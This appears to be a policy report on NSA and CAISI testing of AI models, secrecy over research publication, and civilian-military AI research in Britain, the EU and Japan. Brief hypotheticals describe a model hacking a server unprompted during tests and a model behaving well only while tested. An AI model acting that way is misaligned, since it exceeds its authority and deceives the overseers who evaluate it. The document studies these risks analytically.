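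If the model scored only 40 on hacking but was just as dangerous in biology, the NSA's director would not designate it, so there would be no 30-day review under the order. Testing before release would then depend on whether the developer had an agreement with CAISSI and whether CAISSI had enough staff to test the model in time. If the developer planned to publish the weights, the framework would not apply in any case, and nobody could recall the copies people had downloaded.

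The tests could also miss loss of control. Suppose that in January, during the developer's own tests, the model breaks into another company's server without being told to. A hacking benchmark measures how well a model attacks when asked, so a high score would be little evidence of this behaviour. The NSA might learn of the break-in from the developer, but under the framework as reported, the public would not.

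Officials could close some of these gaps without a new order. The order provides for "the Federal Government" as a whole to have access to models, so the NSA could let CAISI use the 30 days for biological tests. The unpublished framework may provide for that, since Semafor reported that people expected it to mirror evaluations already under way.

### Secret knowledge against public results

There is a strong case for having the NSA test models' hacking abilities. Its staff know which flaws foreign hackers are using and which networks they have entered, and can base tests on that knowledge. A civilian office would have to rely mostly on public puzzles, which may have been in a model's training data. NSA staff also have the clearances and secure computers to try a model against copies of sensitive systems. Secrecy may also help, because published results could show criminals which models are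 worth stealing or misusing.

The drawback is that the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, and a model that finds new flaws helps it do so. Himes argued for early access partly on the grounds that the agency should have the best hacking tools. If the NSA used a model to find a flaw in a widely used router, it could report the flaw to make everyone safer or keep it for spying. The clearing house lets the agency report flaws, but the order does not require it to report every flaw it finds.

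The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the related objection that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. Outsiders lack the information to notice if the threshold is badly chosen. The article proposes that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, and that research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the NSA's standards. These centres have cleared staff and do not depend on AI companies for money. However, the Pentagon would choose them from among its own contractors, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at questioning the Pentagon's interests.

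A civilian tester can let others check its work, which is valuable because tests can be wrong. IARPA's TrojAI programme, for example, produced some perfect scores that later looked much less impressive, and outsiders know this because the results are public. Businesses can also use published findings to choose a model. A civilian tester also has less reason than a military or intelligence agency to see a dangerous ability as an opportunity.

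CAISI is not neutral, though. The Commerce Department promotes American AI companies and has told the office to help them win foreign markets. The department also runs the export controls that cut customers off from Anthropic's models. A few days before the halt, OpenAI called for CAISI to be strengthened. That may reflect respect for its staff, but a company also has reason to prefer a tester that cannot punish it. According to Gao, Anthropic goes further and supports mandatory tests, independent evaluators and a government power to block dangerous models.

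Secrecy is much easier to justify for some parts of testing than for others. The NSA could keep its questions and the details of attacks secret while CAISI published which risks it had examined and whether the developer had fixed the problems it found. The executive order doesn't forbid this, and it would do little harm to security while showing whether anyone had examined biological risks.

This arrangement would be fragile if it depended on the goodwill of whoever is president. A draft bill that the House Science Committee (2026) circulated in June would establish a testing centre at NIST by law, under another new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. A statute would make it harder to dismantle the office or move its work elsewhere. To prevent another halt like the one in June, Congress would also have to require the centre to publish.

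## How security agencies restrict what researchers publish

CAISI is a government office, so the White House could halt its public reports with an instruction. Most AI researchers work for universities or companies, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects their right to publish. To keep their results secret, a security agency needs either a specific legal power over the work or the researchers' cooperation.

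### Legal powers and informal requests

Classification is the agencies' strongest power over publication, but it mostly applies to work the government pays for. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification allows officials to classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. They may not classify basic research that isn't clearly related to national security. An agency that funds a study of missile guidance can therefore limit the results to people with security clearances, but it generally can't classify a theorem that a professor proves on a private grant. Nuclear weapons design is an exception, and so are patent applications. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order an inventor to keep an invention secret even if it paid for none of the work.

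Contracts can also restrict unclassified work. A standard Pentagon clause forbids a contractor to release information about a project without the contracting officer's approval, unless the officer has agreed in writing that the project is fundamental research. Some sponsors ask only for time to read and comment on a paper, which delays publication by a few weeks. Sponsors with a right of approval can block a paper, and many universities refuse money on those terms. AI Forge, by contrast, favours open-source release.

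US export law covers knowledge as well as goods. If an engineer explains a controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in California, the law treats the conversation as an export to China, and the engineer may need a licence. Published information and the results of fundamental research are exempt, but only if the researchers are free to publish. A university can therefore lose the exemption if it accepts a clause requiring the agency's approval before publication. It may then have to obtain licences for foreign students in the laboratory or keep them off the project.

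An informal request needs no legal basis. An official describes a danger, perhaps without giving details, and asks a researcher or company to keep quiet. They may agree because they are persuaded, because the agency is a customer, or because it could use stronger powers later. Informal requests are quick, which helps in an emergency, but there is usually no written decision to appeal, and the public may never hear of them.

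### The 1985 rule on open research

In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was collecting military technology from university laboratories. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, sponsored by the Pentagon and the National Science Foundation, found that much technology had leaked but that little of the leakage came from open research. President Reagan responded in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189).

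The White House directive *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Under the directive, the results of federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency must classify the work, and it must decide whether to do so before awarding the money. Researchers should therefore know at the start whether they can publish, although agencies also review existing grants for possible classification.

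Scientists mostly welcomed the directive. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, in *Physics Today*, called it a milestone. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, found a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum. One gap is that the directive allows any restriction "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which leaves room for export controls because they rest on statutes.

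NSDD-189 is apparently still in force. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, reaffirmed it in November 2001, and Stanford's *National Security Decision Directive 189* presents it as background to the university's research policies. Recent restrictions have concentrated on who takes part in research, and neither of the two described here forbids anyone to publish. In January 2026 the Department of War announced in *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* that companies on a list of Chinese military firms could no longer receive awards for fundamental research. According to AAU, an association of research universities, Congress has also barred Pentagon funding for universities that do fundamental research with certain listed organisations.

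The rule's main weakness for AI is that it covers only federally funded research. Investors and customers pay for most work on frontier models, so a company that discovers something dangerous has no similar promise from the government.

### The cryptography dispute of the late 1970s

Cryptography was the first field of computing in which academics seriously threatened a security agency's near-monopoly. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met exchange secret messages. A year later three researchers at MIT produced RSA, a practical system of this kind.

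In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee and a member of the IEEE, the engineers' professional society, wrote to warn the society that a coming conference on information theory might break arms export rules because foreigners could obtain the papers. The NSA said he had acted on his own, and a Senate inquiry accepted this. The letter led the MIT group to stop mailing out copies of its paper for some months. Stanford's lawyers thought they could defend Hellman in court but were less sure about his students, so he presented their papers himself. The government prosecuted nobody. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised that it would be unconstitutional to make private scientists get approval under these rules before disclosing cryptographic ideas.

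In 1978 the NSA also had a secrecy order placed on an encryption device by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but it backed down within months after he protested publicly. In 1980 it offered to fund part of a proposal that Leonard Adleman, one of RSA's inventors, had sent to the National Science Foundation. Adleman did not want the NSA's money because he feared it would give the agency control over his results.

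Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, wanted legal power to review papers before publication. A study group convened by the American Council on Education would agree only to a voluntary trial, which it recommended in 1981. An author would send a paper to the NSA at about the same time as to a journal. If the agency saw a danger, it would ask for changes and explain them as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could appeal to an advisory committee, but neither the committee nor the NSA could stop publication. Davida, who sat on the study group, dissented because he thought any restraint would harm the field.

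Only some researchers sent in their papers. By most accounts the NSA asked for few changes, and the scheme faded as cryptography grew and spread abroad. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented in 1977. Xerox agreed, but a copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online. The government took no action.

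The public benefited greatly from the research the NSA had tried to restrain, because public-key cryptography now protects online banking and private messages. The agency could answer that the research also gave foreign governments better codes. The resulting harm may have been large, but the evidence for it is secret.

### The reported request of 2026

As recently as July 2026, Anthropic published this kind of research in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. The paper described a strong attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

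The later findings were more serious. On 2 December, the NSA urged the owners of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist future quantum computers, and referred to discoveries by American companies. The next day, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) and *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story, give further details. These accounts rely on unnamed sources.

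The companies gave their own account in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). It doesn't mention a pause or a request. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026).

| | Reported by journalists | Stated on the record |
|---|---|---|
| The findings | The companies have not broken the internet's encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power | OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography; they see no immediate threat to the public |
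| The request | The NSA asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to pause | Neither company mentions a request; both say they consulted the government on what to disclose and when |
| The pauses | Anthropic since October, Google since November, OpenAI more recently | No company has confirmed a pause |
| Further research | A small team at each of OpenAI and Anthropic would coordinate with the NSA; the agency is considering security clearances and a first look at major findings | Both companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods |
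| Customers | The NSA is considering limits on using commercial models to find weaknesses | Both companies are adding safeguards against new attacks on widely used cryptography |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest to confirming the NSA's role. He said on a podcast that "the government correctly has decided they get to make" the decision about who sees such work and when.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) in response to the reports, the day before the statement. She accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully, especially when the owners of vulnerable systems need time to repair them. But she distinguishes delaying disclosure from delaying discovery, because nobody can keep mathematics inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser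 co-founded a company that sells encryption products, an interest she declares in the article. By citing her in their statement, the companies publicly defended the research they had reportedly paused.

Her distinction is sound if the laboratories can keep their findings secure. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work, in which case even unpublished research might help an attacker. A pause reduces that risk, but one of Reuters' sources said it had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. The two companies don't expect to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography until the first half of 2027. A long pause therefore makes sense only if theft is a greater danger than a foreign laboratory finding the same weaknesses on its own.

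The reported request goes further than the 1981 scheme, which let researchers finish their work, read the NSA's objections and publish anyway, under a public procedure. In 2026 the agency reportedly asked companies to stop the research itself, on terms nobody has published. The NSA also has far fewer people to persuade, because only a few companies have models this capable. Those companies have reason to stay on good terms with a government that has already put export controls on two of Anthropic's models.

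The first look that the NSA is considering would resemble the old review but might be compulsory. The agency could use what it learned for spying as well as defence, as it could with early access to new models. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) recalls that the NSA secretly influenced a federal standard for generating cryptographic keys, and that the standards institute withdrew the standard after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013.

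### What secrecy does to safety work

Secrecy can keep a dangerous method from attackers for years. In 1974 IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, which works out a cipher's key by studying how small changes in the input alter the output. They designed a cipher to resist it, and the US government adopted that cipher as the Data Encryption Standard in 1977. At the NSA's request, IBM kept the method secret. Academics did not publish it until about 1990, and Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed the story in 1994. In the meantime, other designers did not know to guard against the method, and the Japanese cipher FEAL, published in 1987, proved weak against it.

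The case for secrecy in December 2026 is similar, because people can switch to post-quantum cryptography without knowing the weaknesses in the older kind. The companies say the new standards do not share those weaknesses.

Secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking whether a system is as safe as its makers believe. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while government agencies held copies of the keys. Its cipher was secret, and five invited experts who examined it found no significant weakness. The next year Matt Blaze of AT&T tested a related device and found a flaw in another part of the system. Each call carried a data field that led the police to the right key, and the receiving chip verified this field with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A caller could try random fields until one passed, which took about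 42 minutes on average, and then make an encrypted call that the police could not unlock. Blaze needed a device to discover this, and most researchers did not have one.

A correct result is less useful when nobody else can check it. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone with the code could check the July attack on HAWK by running it for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. A subtler result, such as the one on AES, may need a computer-checked proof and experts to confirm that the proof states the right theorem. Outsiders have neither code nor a proof for the December findings. Reviery's *What OpenAI and Anthropic’s cryptography statement says, and doesn’t* (2026) criticizes the statement for identifying who found the weaknesses but revealing almost nothing about them.

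The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) quotes two government notices of 2 December that appear to conflict. In one, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In the other, the NSA and two other agencies found no immediate and widespread threat. Outsiders can't settle the conflict, though both notices could be true, since an enemy can record encrypted messages now and read them years later. Software researchers commonly give a manufacturer 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, but OpenAI and Anthropic have given no date for releasing their methods.

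Secret testing can also hide failures that other developers need to know about. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased AI models, without identifying them or explaining what was wrong. If one of them had learned to behave well only during tests, for example, other companies would want to check their own models for the same fault. Someone would first have to tell them what to look for, but could do so without revealing how to build a weapon or break a code.

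## How Britain, the European Union and Japan divide civilian and military research

In the United States, military and civilian agencies compete for the same AI tasks, and no general rule separates their research. Britain, the European Union and Japan each separate the two more clearly, though in different ways, and all three have recently changed how they do it. The sums in the table cover all subjects, not only AI, except those for Britain's AI Security Institute.

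| | Britain | European Union | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who funds military AI research | Ministry of Defence | Member states and the European Defence Fund (over €1 billion in 2026) | Defence ministry, including ¥12.9 billion (roughly $80 million) in 2026 for outside researchers |
| Who funds safety work | AI Security Institute (about £66 million a year) and ARIA, a civilian research agency | Horizon Europe (€95.5 billion for 2021–2027) and the European Commission's AI Office | AI Safety Institute, under the industry ministry |
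| What separates the two | Departmental boundaries | A civilian-only funding rule and a military exemption in the AI Act | Custom and universities' own rules |
| How people and results cross over | Joint projects with defence and intelligence bodies | Published results, and companies that adapt civilian products | Grants to universities, and officials who match civilian projects to military needs |

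### Britain's civilian institute and its defence partners

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute within its science department, DSIT, in 2023. On 14 February 2025 the department renamed it the AI Security Institute (DSIT, 2025). Its American counterpart, CAISI, also dropped "safety" from its name that year. A minister told the House of Commons that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Other parts of the department would deal with bias and discrimination. DIGIT reported that a new team on criminal misuse would work with the Home Office.

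The change narrowed the institute's work less than the name suggests. In a 2025 letter to Parliament, the minister who runs DSIT still listed AI acting without human direction among the dangers to consider. That July the institute launched the Alignment Project, which gives grants of up to £1 million for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. Its fund grew from £15 million to £27 million by February 2026, partly with money from OpenAI and Microsoft. These contributions pay for research that might not otherwise happen, but they also mean that a government institute gets help funding its grants from companies whose models it may test.

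The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which also belongs to the science department, copied DARPA's use of short-term programme managers but not its military mission. It set aside £59 million for a programme called Safeguarded AI, which aims to replace some testing with mathematical proof. Suppose an AI system controls the flow of power through a regional grid. Engineers first write a mathematical model of the grid, then a precise safety requirement, for example that no line may exceed its limit in any weather the model covers. The AI proposes a way to control the flow, along with a proof that it meets the requirement. A separate program, simple enough for people to trust, checks the proof and rejects the proposal if any step fails.

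The operators can therefore use the AI without understanding or trusting it, but they do need to trust the model of the grid. A proof based on a model that leaves out ice on the lines offers no protection in an ice storm. The method suits power networks better than chatbots, because nobody can write a mathematical model of everything users might do with a chatbot's answers. An army could use the same tools, and the law that created ARIA lets ministers direct the agency on national security grounds.

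The Ministry of Defence funds its own AI work, partly through UK Defence Innovation, which has a protected budget of £400 million a year for new technology. The ministry also writes and enforces its own rules for "dependable" AI. Civilian and military work overlap at the AI Security Institute, whose staff work with the ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) to assess what advanced AI could contribute to dual-use science. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, and with the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government set up in 2024.

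The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) presents the partnership with Dstl as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of frontier AI. Public descriptions of the partnership support a more modest conclusion, because they mention assessing AI but not building it into weapons. The partnership also continued an older relationship. In 2023 the head of GCHQ sat on the advisory board of the task force that became the institute.

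Britain's arrangement is easy to change because it rests on ministers' decisions. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, to make defence and security its main concern, and suggested that its future funding might depend on this. No law prevented him from doing so, and a minister could redirect the AI Security Institute just as easily.

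### The European Union's exemption for military AI

Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The main legal reason is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

The exemption depends on how someone uses a system, so the Act can cover some uses of the same software and not others. Suppose a company makes software that finds people in drone video. If it sells the software only to an army, the Act does not apply. If the army then lends its drones to the police to look for a suspect, the police have to make sure that the software complies. If the company also sells it to mountain rescue teams, that product has to comply from the start.

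Frontier models are a partial exception. The article exempts AI "systems", while the Act places separate duties on developers who put general-purpose models on the European market. A developer that sells the same model to the public and to an army must still assess it for the most serious risks. But the Act does not cover a targeting tool that the army builds with the model, so nobody has to show a civilian regulator that the tool works or that its operators can control it.

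The European Defence Fund pays for joint military research and development, worth more than €1 billion in 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Over 5,200 answer EU defence call as €1 billion projects open* (2026). Its founding regulation bars it from supporting lethal autonomous weapons that strike people without meaningful human control over the choice of target, though it may fund work on defences against them. A member state can still develop such a weapon at its own expense.

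### How Horizon is opening to defence

Civilian research has a much larger source of money in Horizon Europe, the Union's main research programme. EUbusiness' *Horizon Europe* (2026) gives its budget as €95.5 billion for 2021–2027. Its regulation requires "an exclusive focus on civil applications". This requirement covers a project's purpose, not the later use of its results. If a team publishes a method to stop trams from misreading signals, an arms company may then use it in a tank.

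The Union has started to relax the rule. In June 2026, as it extended its research funding to defence, it launched a €100 million call for growing defence companies (EUbusiness, *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call*, 2026). On 12 October the member states gave final approval to AGILE, a separate €115 million programme that will support small defence companies and help companies adapt civilian technology for military use (Council of the EU, *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation*, 2026). The European Parliament approved the programme by 536 votes to 101 (The Brussels Times, *MEPs approve €115m defence fund to fast-track tech from lab to battlefield*, 2026).

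A larger change may come with the next Horizon programme, due to start in January 2028. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed that the programme "may support dual-use actions", while purely military research would have its own programme under a new European Competitiveness Fund. Ekaterina Zaharieva, the research commissioner, went further and said Horizon would be "open to dual use by default", according to Science|Business' *Horizon Europe will be dual use default Zaharieva says*. She called the division between civilian and defence applications "very often artificial".

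Governments were more cautious. In September 2025 research ministers accepted dual-use projects only to a limited extent and with conditions (Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme*). Two weeks later, members of the Parliament raised concerns about dual use with Zaharieva (Agence Europe's *MEPs express concerns about simplification and governance of ‘Horizon Europe’ 2028-2034 proposal*). The proposed €175 billion budget is almost twice the current one, so even a small share for dual-use projects could exceed what the defence fund spends in a year.

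On 26 June 2026 the member states agreed on a partial position on Horizon Europe 2028-2034 for negotiations with the Parliament (ERA-LEARN, *Council agrees on partial position on Horizon Europe 2028-2034*, 2026). The European University Association welcomed several improvements on the Commission's text but remained concerned about the programme's governance and openness (EUA, 2026). The programme's final funding depends on a wider agreement about the Union's budget.

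Some European universities have stricter rules. About 70 in Germany have a "civil clause", a promise to do research only for peaceful purposes. Bremen adopted one of the first in 1986. Some clauses bind researchers more firmly than others. In 2024 the state of Bavaria banned them at its public universities, arguing that the armed forces needed the research.

### Japan's universities and the defence ministry

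Many Japanese scientists regretted having helped their country fight the Second World War. In 1950 the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's researchers, pledged that they would never take part in research for war, and it repeated the pledge in 1967. The pledges were not legally binding, but most universities followed them for decades.

In 2015 Japan's defence ministry began to fund basic research by outside researchers that might later have military uses. According to 防衛装備庁's *令和８年度安全保障技術研究推進制度 公募要領 説明資料* (2026), the procurement agency's guide for applicants, a project can receive up to ¥2 billion over five years. Outside experts choose the projects on scientific grounds and do not consider whether the results could be used in weapons. The ministry promises not to restrict publication, classify results or make researchers join later military projects. AI comes first on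 the ministry's list of 23 research themes.

In March 2017 the Science Council argued that the ministry clearly meant to use the results in future equipment, and that the government intervened too much because the ministry's own staff monitored the projects. The council asked universities to set up procedures for judging whether a proposal was appropriate, but it did not forbid anyone to apply. Several universities responded by banning applications.

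| Fiscal year | Budget (¥ billion) | Applications led by universities | Other applications | Awards to universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.3 | 58 | 51 | 4 |
| 2016 | 0.6 | 23 | 21 | 5 |
| 2017 | 11.0 | 22 | 82 | 0 |
| 2018 | 10.1 | 12 | 61 | 3 |
| 2022 | 10.1 | 11 | 91 | 1 |
| 2024 | 10.4 | 44 | 159 | 8 |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 123 | 217 | 20 |
| 2026 | 12.9 | 291 | 269 | 30 |

Most of the fall in university applications happened in 2016, a year before the council's statement. Companies and public institutes also applied less that year, probably because the ministry had accepted only nine of the 109 proposals in the first round. The 2017 figures are better evidence of the statement's effect. The budget grew eighteenfold that year, and applications from companies and public institutes roughly quadrupled, while those from universities did not grow. The council's objection is the most likely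 reason universities held back, although the new money included much larger projects, which may have suited companies better.

### Why Japanese universities came back

University applications for defence research have risen more than 25-fold since 2022. Shinjiro Koizumi, the defence minister, said that academia's attitude to defence had "clearly changed", according to J-CAST ニュース's *小泉進次郎防衛相、防衛研究への大学応募急増を歓迎 「姿勢は明らかに変わってきた」* (2026). He is partly right. Shinshu University, for example, used to bar its staff from applying because the military might use their results. It reversed this policy in November 2025 and won three awards in 2026, including one for storing hydrogen and methane at normal pressure.

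信濃毎日新聞, the Nagano newspaper that reported the Shinshu case, blames financial pressure more than a change in attitude. Its editorial *〈社説〉大学と軍事研究 学問の府の責務手放すな* (2026) notes that state funding for national universities has fallen since 2004 and compares them to a besieged town. It also argues that the Science Council lost some of its independence when the government turned it from a state body into a corporation. Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities ‘cautiously commit’ to defence research* (2026) mentions both money and international tension.

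In 2025 the ministry also began offering grants for researchers' own projects, alongside the research it commissions, and researchers own the inventions they make under these grants. In 2026 it added medicine as a theme, including trauma care and the treatment of post-traumatic stress. Medicine received 11 of that year's 47 awards, ahead of materials with seven and energy with six, according to 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *日本“军事研究”资助应征数激增* (2026), a Russian state agency's summary of a Japanese news report. Part of the increase therefore came from researchers who could not have applied before. AI was not among the three largest fields, so the programme is better evidence of universities' attitude to defence money than of the state of military AI.

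Universities that permit applications may still have their own checks. 名古屋大学's *令和8年度安全保障技術研究推進制度(委託・補助)* (2026), a notice to Nagoya University staff, told anyone wanting to take part to contact the research safety office about three weeks in advance. Nagoya won its first award that year.

Much more civilian research reaches the military by another route. Each year officials look for projects in other ministries' budgets that match military needs, and the defence ministry then follows the results. For 2026 they matched 90 projects worth ¥129.8 billion in energy, sensing and computing alone, according to figures in the Cabinet Secretariat's *総合的な防衛体制の強化に資する取組について（研究開発）*. That sum is about ten times the budget of the grant programme that caused the controversy. A university that refuses the defence ministry's money may therefore still do research that the ministry follows.

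In Japan, too, a civilian body handles AI safety work. The AI Safety Institute, founded in 2024, belongs to an agency under the industry ministry, though the defence ministry is one of several that help to coordinate it. In June 2025 the defence ministry issued its own guidelines on AI in military equipment, which require human involvement in the use of weapons. As in Britain, the defence ministry both seeks the equipment and decides whether it meets the guidelines.

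The next changes would bring universities closer to weapons development. 凤凰网's *日本防卫省拟改革科研体制 扩大与大学及民间企业合作* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the ministry said it planned to turn the existing programme into one that mainly gives grants. *武器開発研究 大学に委託/軍事研究所設置も狙う 防衛省の下請け機関化* (2026), in the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper しんぶん赤旗, described a second plan. From fiscal year 2027 the ministry would set military problems and pay universities to do the basic research, and companies would develop the results. The ministry would also set up campus research institutes open only to people with security clearance. The newspaper opposes all such work, but it quotes the procurement agency and reproduces a government diagram of the scheme. Neither plan has a budget yet.

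### The case for strict separation

Academic freedom is the oldest argument for keeping civilian research separate from military research. Japan's current programme addresses much of this concern, since its researchers can publish whatever they find. But a funder can influence a field without censoring anyone, by choosing the themes. A department that depends on defence money may also find it hard to leave if the terms get worse. For example, a Japanese university that accepted grants with full freedom to publish in 2026 might be asked to host a closed institute two years later, when it had staff and equipment to pay for.

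Trust matters particularly to a body that tests AI, because companies have to give it unreleased models, and the public and other governments have to believe its results. A foreign government might hesitate to tell it about a model's weaknesses if its partners include an intelligence agency that could exploit them. Britain's institute has such partners and American companies still cooperate with it, so close ties to defence do not always destroy trust. But those companies come from an allied country, and a Chinese developer might not cooperate.

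Defence programmes also tend to exclude foreigners. Lead researchers in the Japanese programme must be Japanese citizens. The European Defence Fund mostly excludes companies controlled by countries outside the Union, whereas Horizon's partners include Canada and South Korea. If a Horizon project on detecting hidden behaviour in AI models became dual-use, officials might restrict who could join it or see its data. That would be a loss for safety research, because people in many countries use the same models.

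### The case against it

Zaharieva's main point is hard to dispute for much of AI. A method that stops a camera from misreading an altered sign works as well on an army truck as on a bus. If a civilian team and a military team each develop it, taxpayers pay twice, and each team may miss faults that the other has found. Under a civilian-only rule, soldiers can still read everything that civilian researchers publish, but a hospital cannot read a secret military report on how a model fails.

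Critics of separation can also point to the AI Act. The EU wrote it to make AI safe, but it exempts military systems, which are the most likely to kill people by mistake. An army's own tests may be stricter than a civilian regulator's, but the public has no way to check whether they are.

This second criticism is about who has to obey the safety rules, which dual-use funding would not change. If Horizon opened fully to defence in 2028, a targeting tool would still be exempt from the AI Act. The Union could also keep civilian and military research money separate and still require armies to follow safety rules under an independent inspector with security clearance. Governments that argue for shared research seldom propose shared rules, although sharing the research would give them the methods to write and enforce such rules.

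### What three cases can show

Three cases are too few to show whether separating civilian and military research makes AI safer, and these three differ in many other ways. Britain has nuclear weapons and a close intelligence partnership with the United States. The European Union has no army, and Japan's constitution renounces war. None of them publishes a measure of how safe its military AI is, so their results cannot be compared.

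Despite their different rules, all three have also moved towards closer cooperation, apparently in response to the same pressures: Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and growing doubt about American protection. The European rule has changed most slowly because changing it takes a proposal, a position agreed by 27 governments and a vote in the Parliament, whereas in Britain a minister needed only to write a letter. Putting a rule in law may therefore be useful more because it forces delay and public argument than because it blocks change permanently.

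The British case supports a narrower conclusion, that a civilian institute can work with defence and intelligence bodies and still fund research on loss of control, at least for a few years and under ministers who want it to. The Japanese figures are the most informative because they cover the same universities and ministry for more than a decade. They suggest that a professional norm without legal force can hold for years despite a large increase in funding, then weaken quickly once budgets are tight and respected universities begin to apply for the money.

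## Whether defence funding speeds up or holds back safety work

Matthew Marge, who runs AI Forge for DARPA, defends military spending on safety by arguing that the market will not produce enough of it. A company that sells chatbots usually loses little when one answer is wrong, but an army may lose soldiers, so it has a reason to pay for proof that a system works. It also buys enough to insist on seeing that proof. The White House took a similar view in NSPM-11 when it told security agencies to prioritise research on reliability and control, and to support security research that "the private sector cannot undertake alone".

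Cold War history gives this position some support, because people set strict safety limits during that arms race. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr recommended that nuclear power should cause no more than 100 deaths a year per million people, and that designers should aim for 0.1. The Pentagon also has a safety standard, MIL-STD-882, which tells engineers to remove hazards where they can and reduce the rest. But Starr's limits were for civilian power stations, and the weapons programme was less careful. In 1949 the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, deliberately released radioactive iodine in a secret test.

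Khlaaf and Myers West, who tell this history as critics of military AI, argue that companies and AI safety groups now use a supposed race with China, along with speculation about human extinction, to justify risks that the older standards would rule out. Starr thought engineers should measure a risk and leave democratic institutions to decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West add that enemies could exploit unreliable models in weapons or power grids, so lowering the standard to beat China might help it instead.

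In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) worry more about the race itself. They think a country that races could be overtaken anyway, provoke a war, or lose control of its own AI. They also expect governments to want AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. If so, research that makes AI do what its operators want may only give a state a weapon it can control more reliably.

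Neither group of critics would be happy with current policy, but they would spend the money differently. Khlaaf and Myers West want traditional safety engineering, and many of today's models would probably fail a military test by its standards. Rendall and colleagues want governments to work together on the risk of losing control of AI, which they take seriously and Khlaaf and Myers West call speculative.

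The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy supports the charge that the department favours speed. In the strategy, the Department of War (2026) told managers to treat obstacles as if the country were at war, and listed testing and certification among the areas where obstacles should be removed. That could mean running tests faster or skipping them. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Future funding for AI tools depends mainly on how much staff use them and how they affect missions.

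Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticises the Pentagon for measuring success by the rate of adoption rather than reliability. This is a little unfair, because the Pentagon also considers the effect on missions. But a rare, serious fault may not affect either measure until it happens. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney, a Navy officer, discusses the demand for speed alongside binding requirements in the 2026 defence act. The board cannot waive these requirements, so Congress can protect a test by writing it into law.

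### Steerability and obedience

NSPM-11's definition of steerability helps to test the charge about obedience. The memorandum requires military and intelligence AI to be "steerable", meaning that a system's internal behaviour can be shaped "to pursue a given set of objectives". The definition does not specify who sets the objectives or whether they are good.

Judging by the wording of the four definitions, the critics are right. If a commander pointed the hypothetical targeting aid at a refugee camp and it found every tent, it would be perfectly steerable. It could also meet the memorandum's definitions of reliability (performing as required, without failure, under given conditions) and robustness (keeping up its performance in varied circumstances, including ones its designers did not intend). It would be controllable too, because officers could monitor and correct it throughout.

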